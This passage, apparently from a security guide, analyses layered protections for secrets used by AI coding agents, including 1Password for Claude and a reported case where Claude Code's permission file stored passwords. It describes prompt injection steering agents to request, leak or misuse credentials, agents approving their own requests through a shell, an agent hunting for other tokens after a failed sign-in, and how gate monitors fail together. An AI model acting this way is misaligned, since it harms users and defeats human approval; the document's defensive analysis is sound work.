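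### The cost of short lifetimes

Short credential lifetimes can interrupt long tasks, such as a migration that rebuilds a large table and may take an hour. PostgreSQL won't cut off an open connection when the credential expires, but a script that opens a new connection for each step will fail at the first step after expiry. Unless the steps form a single transaction, which the database completes or cancels as a whole, the failure may leave the database half changed. Many web services check the token on every request, so a task that uses them can stop at any point.

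Agents can also react badly to the interruption. In Anthropic's account of auto mode, an agent went looking for other tokens after a sign-in failed, and an expired password causes the same failure. If a credential is short-lived and a static password sits in a nearby file, the agent may switch from the safe credential to the dangerous one. The error message should at least include instructions for getting a replacement.

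A shorter approval window interrupts the developer more often and adds to approval fatigue. A shorter credential lifetime need not produce more prompts, because a program outside the agent can renew the password until the task ends or reaches its maximum time. However, someone has to build and maintain that program, and if the secret manager goes down, every agent whose password expires during the outage stops working too. For a database with customers' data, a shorter lifetime is usually worth the extra work and the risk of outages. For a test database with invented customers, a static password may be adequate.

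## Why one failed layer need not defeat the others

Every control described so far sometimes fails. The usual argument for combining imperfect controls is defence in depth, which means placing several protections between a hazard and the harm it could cause.

The US standards institute NIST defines *defense-in-depth* in its glossary as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers across an organisation, a definition broad enough to cover almost any set of precautions. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) sets stricter requirements. Barriers should stand along the sequence of events that leads to a loss, protection should not rely on any single barrier, and successive barriers should differ in kind. A person's approval, software that hides a password and a database that rejects the password after 15 minutes meet these requirements, at least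 in principle.

Nuclear engineers have worked the idea out in detail. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels, from preventing abnormal operation to protecting the public after a release of radioactive material. Each level comes into play if the one before it fails. The report sets the goal that a failure at one level should not spread to the next, and calls independence between levels a key element in meeting it. Having several levels doesn't guarantee that independence, so engineers have to design for it.

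The advisers add that having several levels doesn't justify running a plant with one of them missing. By the same reasoning, a team that knows its approval page is broken shouldn't keep releasing production passwords just because the passwords will expire. The advisers also put prevention first, since a plant becomes harder to predict once it leaves normal operation. Secrets are similar, because after a wrongful release the team may not know where the copies are.

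### The argument and its premises

Applied to secrets, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The controls act at different moments.
2. They reduce different things.
3. They depend on different enforcers.
4. Therefore, when one control fails, the others still work.

The controls act at different times, so a later one can still work after an earlier one fails. Suppose a secret manager issues a temporary password for the migration. The developer decides at 14:00 whether to release it, the limits on copying apply while the agent works, and the database rejects the password from 14:15. If she approves a request she should have refused, the database still rejects the password on time. But a later control helps only if the harm hasn't happened yet. If the agent deletes the users table at 14:01, the password expires too late to prevent it. A thief who reads a password from a configuration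 file bypasses the consent gate.

The controls also reduce different things: wrongful releases, copies, and the time for which a copy works. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, treats layers of defence as complements rather than substitutes, because each addresses a different kind of failure. Controls that do different jobs are less likely to share a weakness, but they can't always replace one another. More careful approval can't make a leaked password expire, for example, and only one of the controls may protect against a particular harm.

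Of the differences between the layers, having separate enforcers is the easiest to lose. A person enforces the consent gate, the model or some software limits copying, and the service enforces the credential's lifetime. *The security principles guiding 1Password’s approach to AI* (DePriest, 2025) argues that users should approve access in a prompt from their operating system or password manager, never in a chat message, because a model's message could describe different access from what the user is granting. *Securing the agentic future* (Srinivas, 2025) similarly rules out sending raw credentials over MCP because a model's behaviour is too unpredictable for a channel that carries secrets. Both authors write for 1Password, which sells products built on these principles, but the reasoning holds for any vendor.

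In Agent Vault, the consent gate and the handling instruction can both depend on the agent, because an agent with a shell may be able to approve its own requests. One piece of injected text could defeat both controls, which would be a common-cause failure. The remaining enforcer is the database, but its password is static and doesn't expire when the approval window closes. A developer with an approval page, a written rule and a 15-minute approval window may therefore have no effective layer against this attack.

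### Three different claims

The statement that one failed layer need not defeat the others can mean three things:

- Failure doesn't always spread. At least sometimes, one control fails and another still prevents or limits the harm.
- Failures are statistically independent. When one control fails, another is no more likely to fail than usual.
- The remaining risk is small. Harm is rare enough, and mild enough, to accept.

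The premises support the claim that one control's failure doesn't always spread to the others, and a single case is enough to prove it. But they don't show that failures are independent. Suppose two controls each fail on 10 of 100 bad requests. If their failures are independent, both will fail on about one request. If they share most of their weaknesses, both may fail on the same nine. Each control still catches one request that the other misses, but about nine times as many bad requests get through.

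Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested automatic gates for agents' actions. One gate used 174 fixed rules to search each action's text for dangerous patterns. The others were language models that judged the action. Yang ran them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a gate should block.

| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
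|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the model failed almost independently, but the two models' failures overlapped. When one model missed a dangerous action, the other caught it about half the time. Both missed the same action almost five times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

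*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson that found the same pattern in people. Programmers wrote separate versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Yang couldn't determine how far this explains the models' joint failures. The difficulty of the actions accounted for between 31.8 and 61.8 percent of the overlap, depending on the method.

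A different kind of gate can therefore add more protection than another good gate of the same kind. The rules caught 17 to 28 dangerous actions that a group of three models had missed, depending on which models were in the group. Adding a fourth model instead caught 0 to 13. These counts treat a verdict of "ask a person" as a miss. If it counts as a catch, the rules' advantage shrinks to between one and three actions per group, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on whether a careful person is available to ask.

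Improving one layer may also add nothing to the system's protection. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but they caught nothing that any group of three models had missed. NIST makes the general point that a system's trustworthiness doesn't follow from that of its parts, so engineers have to judge the system as a whole.

Yang's experiment tested actions in general rather than releases of secrets, and it included no human reviewers or attackers who adapted to the gates. The rules had also benefited from earlier work on many of the same actions. In a field the rules didn't target, they missed 52.9 percent of the dangerous actions. On a separate collection where every gate missed most of the dangerous actions, the rules and the models came only about halfway to independence. The experiment is good evidence that independence depends on which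 controls are paired, but a team can't assume that the 1.3 percent figure applies to its own system.

Even independent controls can leave a large risk. Three that each fail half the time let one bad request in eight through. Dependence can matter even more when there are many layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. Ten of them would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if a single cause defeated them all.

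The IAEA advisers point out that independence also makes a risk easier to estimate. When several levels are independent, each needs only moderate reliability, so it fails often enough for engineers to measure its failure rate. A control that works alone has to be far more reliable, so data on its failures are scarce.

### Calculating the theft of a copy

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers without saying how much a layer is worth. It multiplies the layers' miss rates and corrects the result where the layers don't fail independently. Suppose an agent makes a request that the developer ought to refuse. The calculation for a stolen copy of a secret then uses three probabilities.

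- *a* is the chance that the gate releases the secret anyway.
- *b* is the chance that a copy forms, given the wrongful release.
- *c* is the chance that a thief uses the copy before the credential expires, given that the copy exists.

With the illustrative values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance of theft is

a × b × c = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002

or 1 in 500. Setting a factor to 1 removes that layer entirely.

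| Layers in place | Calculation | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.002 (1 in 500) |
| No gate | 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 (1 in 50) |
| No limit on copying | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.01 (1 in 100) |
| No expiry | 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 | 0.02 (1 in 50) |

Losing a layer makes theft five or ten times as likely, but still far from certain. This is the most favourable case for defence in depth, and it probably exaggerates what each layer contributes, because it assumes that the step a layer guards against would always happen without it. An agent without a handling instruction doesn't copy every password it receives. If copies would form after 25 percent of releases without the instruction and after 20 percent with it, the instruction reduces theft by a fifth, not by the four-fifths that this assumption implies.

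The 0.1 for *c* is close to the 12 percent calculated earlier for a 15-minute credential and a thief who takes an hour on average. Nobody seems to have measured *b*. The value for *a* is optimistic, since Anthropic's testers approved more than 86 percent of the dangerous commands they saw. If *a* is 0.86 instead of 0.1, the chance of theft is about 0.017, almost as high as with no gate.

Multiplying these factors doesn't assume independence, because *b* covers only wrongful releases and *c* covers only the copies that follow from them. Taking their values from other circumstances does introduce that assumption. For example, a team might watch its agents on ordinary tasks and find copies after 20 percent of releases. But if injected text caused the wrongful request, the same text may also contain an instruction to post the password somewhere. If that raises *b* to 0.9, the chance of theft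 is 0.009, four and a half times the original estimate.

The row without a gate also applies to every release the developer was right to approve, since only copying limits and expiry reduce the risk from those. Proper releases are much more common than wrongful ones. If an agent makes 100 proper requests for each wrongful one, these values give about 2 expected thefts from the proper releases and 0.002 from the wrongful one. The numbers are far too high for copies on a laptop that no thief ever searches, but the comparison shows why a perfect gate would leave most of this risk in place.

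### When the agent misuses its access directly

An agent can do harm even if no one steals the password. The injected line on the help page might be an instruction to delete the users table, which the agent can do with the access it already has. This path skips *b*. Neither a rule against echoing the password nor a broker that hides it but passes on every command would prevent this.

The chance of harm is then the chance of a wrongful release multiplied by the chance that the agent does the damage before its access ends. If an attacker's instruction prompted the request, the agent already has a reason to act at once. With 0.1 for the first factor and an illustrative 0.9 for the second, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is 45 times the chance of theft.

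The two paths add up to at most 0.092. Preventing every copy would reduce this to 0.09, while a gate that let through half as many bad requests would reduce it to 0.046. The path with the fewest layers can account for most of the total, however well the others are defended. A team that measured only stolen copies could therefore spend months on the smaller problem.

Expiry limits only the duration of this kind of misuse. An agent that copies customers' records at a steady rate gets 36 times as many in nine hours as in 15 minutes, so a shorter lifetime could prevent most of the loss, but it wouldn't prevent a deletion that takes seconds. Narrow permissions would help in both cases.

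### 1Password for Claude

1Password and Anthropic launched a product in July 2026 that combines all three controls. It lets Claude sign in to websites with logins from the user's password manager. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta for paid plans on macOS. The companies' published description of the design is fairly detailed, but it doesn't show how well the product works.

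The product fills in web forms, so it couldn't supply a connection string to the migration script. Suppose instead that the developer's database has a web console, and she asks Claude to sign in there and add the column. 1Password describes the process as follows:

1. The first time, the 1Password app checks the digital signature of Claude's desktop app to confirm that Anthropic published it. The developer then confirms the pairing.
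2. When Claude starts a session, 1Password issues cryptographic keys for that session. Every later request must prove possession of those keys.
3. Claude names the site and can add a short reason. 1Password treats both as unverified claims, which it uses to find matching logins and displays as plain text.
4. A prompt lists the matching logins. The developer can approve, choose a different login, add others or refuse. She confirms with a fingerprint or another biometric check.
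5. The approved login travels in encrypted form to 1Password's browser extension, which keeps it in memory and never writes it to disk.
6. Claude stops reading the page. The extension fills in the password, submits the form and checks that the submission worked. If it failed, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks again.
7. The extension destroys its copy when Claude signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at the latest.

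Claude receives the login's title, the user name, the saved websites and a report of success or failure. While Claude controls a browser tab, a feature called Agentic Mode removes 1Password's buttons and suggestions from the page. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) warns that without this feature, an agent could try to operate the extension.

1Password advertises that there are no standing approvals, because each new session needs a new prompt. Within a session, though, one approval can cover several steps. ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* reports that Claude can use logins for several sites in one task without a prompt at each step. In practice, the approval ends with the session and lasts at most nine hours. That cap does not change how long the credentials themselves remain valid.

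### If one part fails

Suppose an injected instruction leads Claude to request the console login when its task doesn't need it, and the developer approves out of habit. The consent gate has failed, but Claude still never receives the password, so it can't put it in a reply, a script or a commit. The password can't reach a phishing site either, because the extension fills a login only into a page that matches the website saved with it. The agents in CredLeakBench often sent account details to phishing pages, so having the extension decide where a login goes, rather than the model, is a considerable improvement. But Claude is now signed in to the real console and can carry out the rest of the injected instruction there.

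The user can undermine the website check. If 1Password doesn't suggest the expected login, its help page advises the user to check that the saved website exactly matches the address of the sign-in page, and to update it if necessary. That is sensible when a genuine site has a new address, but on a convincing fake, a user who followed the advice would add the attacker's address to her login, and the extension would then fill in the password there once she approved the request.

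If the hiding fails instead, the password enters Claude's context. This could happen if Claude resumed reading too early, or if the site displayed the password on the next page. According to Cohen and Culea, 1Password checks the page for exposed secrets after filling, which should catch some of these cases. If the check misses one, the earlier approval still limits the loss to the logins that the developer selected, and the rest of her vault stays encrypted. She can see which passwords to change from the usage history in her account.

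Expiry hardly helps with a password exposed in this way. Srinivas warns that there is no strong way to revoke a secret once it is in a model's context, and recommends that any credential an agent receives be short-lived and easy to revoke. An ordinary website password meets neither condition. But if the account also requires a one-time code, a thief who has only the password can't sign in, and a stolen code usually stops working within about a minute.

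Each session has its own keys, which limits the damage if one session's keys are stolen. An attacker with those keys could pose as that session and request the use of its approved logins, but could not reach the logins of other sessions. Any new login would need another prompt, and the system would still fill in logins only on matching sites.

If Claude never signals that its task is complete, the extension keeps the login until the browser closes or nine hours have passed. If the nine-hour cap also failed, Claude could keep signing in without a new approval, but it still couldn't read the password or use the rest of the vault. The website decides how long Claude stays signed in, so a console session that is already open can continue after the extension destroys its copy of the password at nine hours.

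A failure of Agentic Mode could be worse, because more than one layer depends on it. If the vault was unlocked and 1Password's ordinary suggestions reappeared on the page, Claude might be able to click one without the developer's approval. Claude would probably also keep reading the page while the extension filled in the password. The website check would still apply.

### The risks that 1Password accepts

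1Password lists four risks that its design doesn't remove.

- A compromised computer. An attacker with administrative rights, or who can run code under the user's account, can interfere with the protections. The approval prompt, the session keys and the filling all operate on that one Mac, so they can fall together.
- Trust in the paired application. After pairing, 1Password relies on Claude's desktop app to identify its own sessions. If an attacker took over the app, it could request credentials, but each release would still need approval in a prompt that names the app. The prompt would name Claude, which is what the user expects to see, so she would have to notice that the request didn't fit her task.
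- The website's handling of the password. After the form is submitted, the site and any script running on its page have the values. The approval and the website check limit which site receives them, and nothing in 1Password can limit what it does next. The same is true when a person signs in by hand.
- The agent's conduct once signed in. 1Password protects the storage, approval and delivery of the credential. Anthropic's safeguards and the account's permissions have to control everything that Claude does afterwards.

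The agent's conduct is probably the most important of these in everyday use, because it can cause harm without a compromised computer or a dishonest website. Cohen and Culea suggest that a small business owner could have Claude sign in to the payment service Stripe and summarise revenue. The summary only requires reading, but the owner's login may also allow changes, which an injected instruction could exploit. Digital Trends' *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys* advises starting with a tightly defined task on a low-risk account. An account that can only read reports would be better still, if the service offers one.

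In October 2026, 1Password (2026) announced that it was extending the design to agents from other companies, including Meta and OpenAI, though some of the integrations were still to come. Each agent proves its identity with its own digital key, and the person approves the request on her own device. The password is protected in the same way for every agent, but the agents still act inside signed-in accounts, where the limits on their conduct will differ by company.

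The table lists common failures and the layers that still help after each one, for 1Password for Claude and for agents that use secrets in other ways.

| Failure | Consent gate | Limits on copying | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves a bad request | Failed | Hiding the value prevents the agent from leaking it, but not from misusing its access | Limits how long misuse can last |
| The agent copies a secret into a log or file | Limits which secrets the agent has | Failed | Makes the copy useless, if the credential itself expires |
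| The credential never expires | Still controls new releases | Leave fewer copies to steal | Failed |
| Injected text steers the agent after a proper release | No help until the agent needs another secret | Hiding the value still prevents a leak; an instruction may not | Limits how long misuse can last |
| A thief reads a secret from a configuration file | No help | No help for the copy in the file | Helps if the credential is short-lived |
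| An attacker controls the paired application | Helps if the person notices that the request is out of place | The password manager still fills only matching sites | Ends the session's access to approved logins |
| The website misuses the submitted password | Limits which login the site receives | No help | Helps only with one-time codes and temporary passwords |
| An attacker controls the user's computer | May fail | May fail | A short credential lifetime limits later use elsewhere |

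## How failures spread from one layer to another

A single event, such as malware on the developer's computer, can defeat several layers at once. One layer may also weaken another while working as its designers intended. For example, in November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported a case in which a consent gate saved copies of the secrets contained in the commands that people approved.

### Approvals that stored passwords

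Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands, and users can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the first such approval makes Claude Code create a project settings file named `.claude/settings.local.json`. Each approval becomes a rule in that file. Some rules are patterns that cover every command starting in a certain way, and others record one exact command. GitLab's guide *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows a sample file with a pattern that permits any `npm test` command and an exact rule that records a complete web request, including its access token.

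Suppose the agent puts the connection string in front of the migration command, and the developer picks "don't ask again" because she expects to run the migration several times. If Claude Code saves the exact command to recognise it next time, it also saves the connection string's password in plain text. This can happen even though she approved the right secret for the right purpose and no attacker was involved.

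Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two current Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. According to the technology news site iTnews, Apiiro concluded that the fault is in Claude Code, not the model. A model that followed instructions more reliably would therefore help only a little. A handling instruction might get it to leave the password out of the command, but if the command does include the password, ordinary application code writes it to disk.

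Apiiro searched public GitHub for copies of the file from 1 to 3 November, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). It found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories. At least one secret appeared in 1,122 of them (1.1 percent), and together these files held 1,379 distinct secrets. More than a third gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 keys for the hosted database service Supabase. The files also contained 43 logins for public servers, some with the administrator's password. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected, and one had exposed the owner password for a medical-records app's database.

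Apiiro then added older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts. This brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. That total already includes the smaller figure, and Menow's *Claude Code* warns readers not to add the two together.

Apiiro classified the secrets by format and context and did not test whether they worked, so an unknown number may have been expired or fake. One organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

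GitGuardian published a different count on 9 November, covering everything pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including anything since removed. It found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects, and 5,343 of them (about 17 percent) worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 by October, before Apiiro had published anything. GitGuardian doesn't know what changed. Both companies sell security tools, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the threat but not to invent a 92 percent fall. That fall suggests the worst was over by the time the case became news.

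### How the files got out, and Anthropic's reply

When Claude Code creates the file, it tries to keep it private by adding the file's name to the developer's personal list of files that Git should ignore. That list stays on one computer. According to Apiiro's report, which Cybernews quotes, the list doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine, a folder that becomes a repository later, or a file that someone has already committed.

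Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, acknowledged on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code had not removed secrets from what it saved. His team planned to try basic secret scanning and a version of auto mode that catches such commands, though he said these might not solve the problem. In the meantime, he recommended auto mode over permission rules, along with the secret scanning that GitHub and other hosts provide. When a reader pointed out that the same exposure could occur in auto mode, he replied "Yeah good catch". Xataka's *Pulsar “Sí, y no vuelvas a preguntar” en Claude Code parecía inofensivo* adds that Anthropic issued no formal statement and set no date for either planned change.

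GitGuardian's evidence contradicts Cherny's further claim that people must have created the exposed files by hand and checked them in. He reasoned that Claude Code excludes the file whenever it creates one, but that exclusion has gaps. In about 3,000 occurrences that GitGuardian reviewed, every secret was in a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. Apiiro found secrets in the file in 1,105 repositories, and in 539 of them Claude was a co-author of the commit that changed it. Co-authorship doesn't establish who chose the files, since the developer may have told Claude to commit everything, but Claude should still have questioned those commits.

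Users had been reporting the problem since August 2025. In April 2026 the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry, and found 428 copies of the file, 33 of which contained credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Lakera credits the discovery to Kirill Efimov, who had posted about such files on LinkedIn. The problem was still easy to overlook. UpGuard, another security company, analysed the permissions in 18,470 Claude configuration files from GitHub and described files of this kind as containing no credentials.

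### Which layers failed, and which would have helped

The consent gate failed in how it stored the developers' answers. Nothing in the case suggests that they approved the wrong commands. Standing approvals were already known to let later requests through unseen. In this case, the standing approval also produced an echo, so it weakened the limits on copying too.

When a developer picks "don't ask again" for a command that contains a password, the resulting exact-command rule saves a copy of the password to a file, even if the password was released properly. Reading every command carefully before approving it doesn't prevent this.

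The exclusion list, a technical restriction, failed because it protected a computer rather than the project. Secret scanners were the next chance to stop the leak. Of the 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, but both missed 215. Scanners look for known key formats or long random strings, so they can miss a password typed into a database command, which can look like any other word. Cybernews' *Hackers have it too easy* reports that GitHub's default protection blocks many access tokens but misses database login strings, and that developers can override a block.

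These figures also allow a check on independence. Gitleaks missed 49.7 percent of the files and TruffleHog 42.7 percent. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 238 files, slightly more than the 215 that they did miss. The two scanners therefore failed about as separately as a team could hope, and together they still let almost one file in five through. (The real share may be higher, because a file whose secrets Apiiro also overlooked isn't among the 1,122.)

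Expiry would have limited the harm most. Deleting the file leaves earlier versions in Git's history and copies in other people's projects. Apiiro identified 211 such copies in public. GitGuardian found another 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, where people distribute packaged software, and one access token for the web company Cloudflare appeared in 559 versions of a single image. Nobody can reliably remove all these copies, but a database password that lasts 15 minutes would often have expired before the developer committed the file.

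This kind of approval stops working when a temporary password is replaced, though, because the command changes and no longer matches the saved rule. Claude Code would ask about the migration every time, and every "don't ask again" would add one more expired password to the file. A developer who wanted the prompts to stop would have to approve a broader pattern.

Even a file that never leaves the laptop is a risk. The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 ran the TruffleHog scanner on its victims' files, and TruffleHog recognised more than half of the files in Apiiro's collection. A project's settings file was unlikely to contain a password before agents started saving commands there.

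### From short windows to open vaults

One layer can also weaken another through its effect on the person who operates them. Suppose a team worried about leaks shortens its approval windows. The developer gets more prompts and begins to approve them by habit. Eventually she grants a standing approval over a whole vault to stop the prompts, which leaves the team with less control than before. Each step is plausible, but some are better supported by evidence than others.

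Shorter windows bring more prompts as long as the agent keeps fetching the secret. An agent that fetches the connection string every ten minutes for three hours makes 18 requests. A 60-minute window produces 3 prompts, a 15-minute window produces 9, and no window produces 18. But an agent that keeps the password in its context doesn't need to fetch it again, so it may cause only one prompt regardless of the window.

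Some evidence suggests that more prompts lead to habitual approval. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but Yan found that a shorter list of prompts didn't improve decisions in a brief session. Neither experiment involved requests for secrets.

The evidence that habit leads to standing approval is mostly indirect. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" because frequent prompts are tiresome, and loonshoot suggests vault-wide windows for developers who don't want repeated interruptions. Zhong and colleagues found a similar problem with sandboxes. When a command fails inside a sandbox, some coding agents offer to run it again outside, and repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox. Apiiro's search shows that many developers have granted standing approvals, but not whether fatigue was the reason. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who receive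 more requests for secrets choose wider approvals, so this last step remains a conjecture.

Even without fatigue, a developer can start with an open vault by copying loonshoot's first sample configuration for 1Password, which sets Agent Vault's window to the whole vault.

Open windows also make later prompts less informative. When an agent asks Agent Vault for several secrets at once, the approval page lists only the ones that aren't already covered by an open window. The developer may approve a minor key without seeing that the same request returns the database password.

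The team can make a rough estimate of what it could lose by multiplying the number of accessible secrets by the minutes of access. One secret open for 60 minutes is 60 secret-minutes, and a vault of 20 secrets open for 15 minutes is 300. Switching from the first arrangement to the second would give the team five times as much open access, even though the window is three quarters shorter.

### One cause, several failures

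A common cause affects several controls directly, without a chain of steps. Injected text is the clearest example. The developer judges a request partly by the reason on her screen, and the handling instruction protects the password only if the agent obeys it. The same model writes the reason and decides whether to obey, using the same context, so the two checks the team counted both depend on one model's judgement. If a line on a help page changes the model's goal, the model may give a reason that suits the new goal and also ignore the handling instruction that conflicts with it.

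The approver has some information that the injected text can't alter. She knows which task she set, and software can determine which secret the agent requested. Even if the stated reason is convincing, an alert developer could still refuse the request because the migration has no use for that secret. The common cause therefore weakens the gate in most designs and makes it useless only in some.

The consent gate is useless when the agent can reach the approval channel, as it sometimes can in Agent Vault, because a compromised agent may then approve its own requests. For high-security environments, loonshoot suggests restricting the approval page to certain network addresses or a private network. This blocks outsiders but does little to stop an agent that runs on the same machine as the approval server.

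Access to a shell often defeats several restrictions at once. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the software restricted the agent's built-in file tools but not its shell commands. A team that lists "no reading of password files" and "no writing outside the project" as two controls may lose both at once if neither covers shell commands.

The same 290 reports give some idea of how often failures coincide. Models followed injected instructions in 21 reports and failed to follow the user's own instructions in 56. In 38 of those 56 the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the context, with some overlap. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the software that runs its tools in 218 and the user's review in 105. These add up to 491, so at least 101 reports must involve two or more of the three causes. That figure is a poor guide to how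 often layers fail together in ordinary use, because an error that the next layer catches seldom becomes a public report. Failures that coincide also need not share a cause, since a model's mistake and a badly written filter can occur together by chance.

### What a common cause does to the total

The calculation for theft multiplied three chances: *a* for a wrongful release, *b* for a copy and *c* for use before expiry. With 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the result was 0.002. Now suppose that in a share *q* of the bad requests, one cause defeats both the gate and the limits on copying, so that *a* and *b* are both 1. The original values hold for the rest. The chance of theft becomes

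(1 − q) × a × b × c + q × c

If *q* is 2 percent, the total roughly doubles.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| No common cause | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.002 (1 in 500) |
| Common cause in 2% of cases | 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.1 | About 0.004 (1 in 250) |
| The same, with a static secret (*c* = 1) | 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 1 | About 0.04 (1 in 25) |
| The common cause also defeats expiry | 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 1 | About 0.022 (1 in 45) |

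This small share has a large effect because the gate and the limits on copying, if they fail independently, both fail in only 2 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.2). Once *q* reaches the product of *a* and *b*, a common cause adds about as much risk as all the independent failures. Good layers are therefore more sensitive to common causes than poor ones. If the team halved both *a* and *b*, the risk from independent failures would fall by three quarters, but the total would fall only from about 0.004 to 0.0025. Halving *c* would halve the total, since *c* appears in both terms.

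The team loses that advantage if the secret is static. Setting *c* to 1 assumes that a thief eventually finds every copy, which is too pessimistic for a transcript on a laptop but fairly realistic for a file on GitHub. The last row of the table covers a cause that affects expiry too, for example because the attacker can renew the password or has a program on the computer that uses the password immediately.

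The 2 percent is an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real share. It could be much larger, because *q* is a share of bad requests only, and injected text is one of the main causes of those. If injected text caused half of them and defeated both controls each time, the chance of theft would be 0.051, or about 1 in 20. That assumption isn't far-fetched in a system where the agent can approve its own requests and only an instruction protects the password.

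### Ways to keep layers separate

Using separate enforcers is the most direct way to keep a failure in one layer from spreading to another. If the agent can't operate the approval prompt, injected text can influence the approval decision only through what the agent requests and the reason it gives. A broker that runs under its own user account makes the handling instruction unnecessary, because the agent has no password to repeat.

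The gate's settings and records need the same separation. Agent Vault can read its windows and scopes from a file in the project folder, where coding agents normally edit files, so a team should keep that file somewhere the agent can't write to. An administrator could also cap the scope of a window, which would prevent a tired developer from opening a whole vault. Agent Vault can send every approval and refusal to an outside logging service. An agent that alters the local log can't alter entries that have already reached the service, and the developer can check them for approvals she never gave. However, Agent Vault releases the secret even if the log entry fails to send, so somebody has to check for missing entries.

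Approvals that record references instead of values would address the leak that Apiiro found. If the migration command contains `$DATABASE_URL` or a placeholder, Claude Code can save the exact command and the file will hold only a name. Apiiro recommends this, and also advises developers to approve patterns instead of literal commands. A pattern keeps the password out of the file, but it may permit far more than the developer intended. A rule for `npm test` is fairly narrow, whereas one that covers every web request lets the agent send anything to anyone. An exact command with a reference permits only one operation, contains no secret, and still matches after the password changes.

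Checks on a server can back this up, because they don't depend on how each laptop is configured. GitLab lets a team reject any push that adds Claude Code's local settings file, and on its most expensive plan it can also search every push for secrets, whatever the file's name. The two checks should share few weaknesses, because the name rule blocks the file even if it contains a password that no scanner would recognise, and the search can find a token in a file that nobody thought to prohibit. A team could easily miss that the name rule checks only files that a push adds, so it ignores changes to a copy that Git already tracks, and that a rule for a group of projects applies only to projects created afterwards. A team that switches the rule on without removing existing copies may wrongly believe that it covers them.

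When the service itself enforces credential expiry, this last layer works independently of the others, provided that the agent controls neither renewal nor account creation. If a service offers only static secrets, someone has to revoke them by hand. Apiiro advises replacing every credential the settings file has ever held before cleaning up the file.
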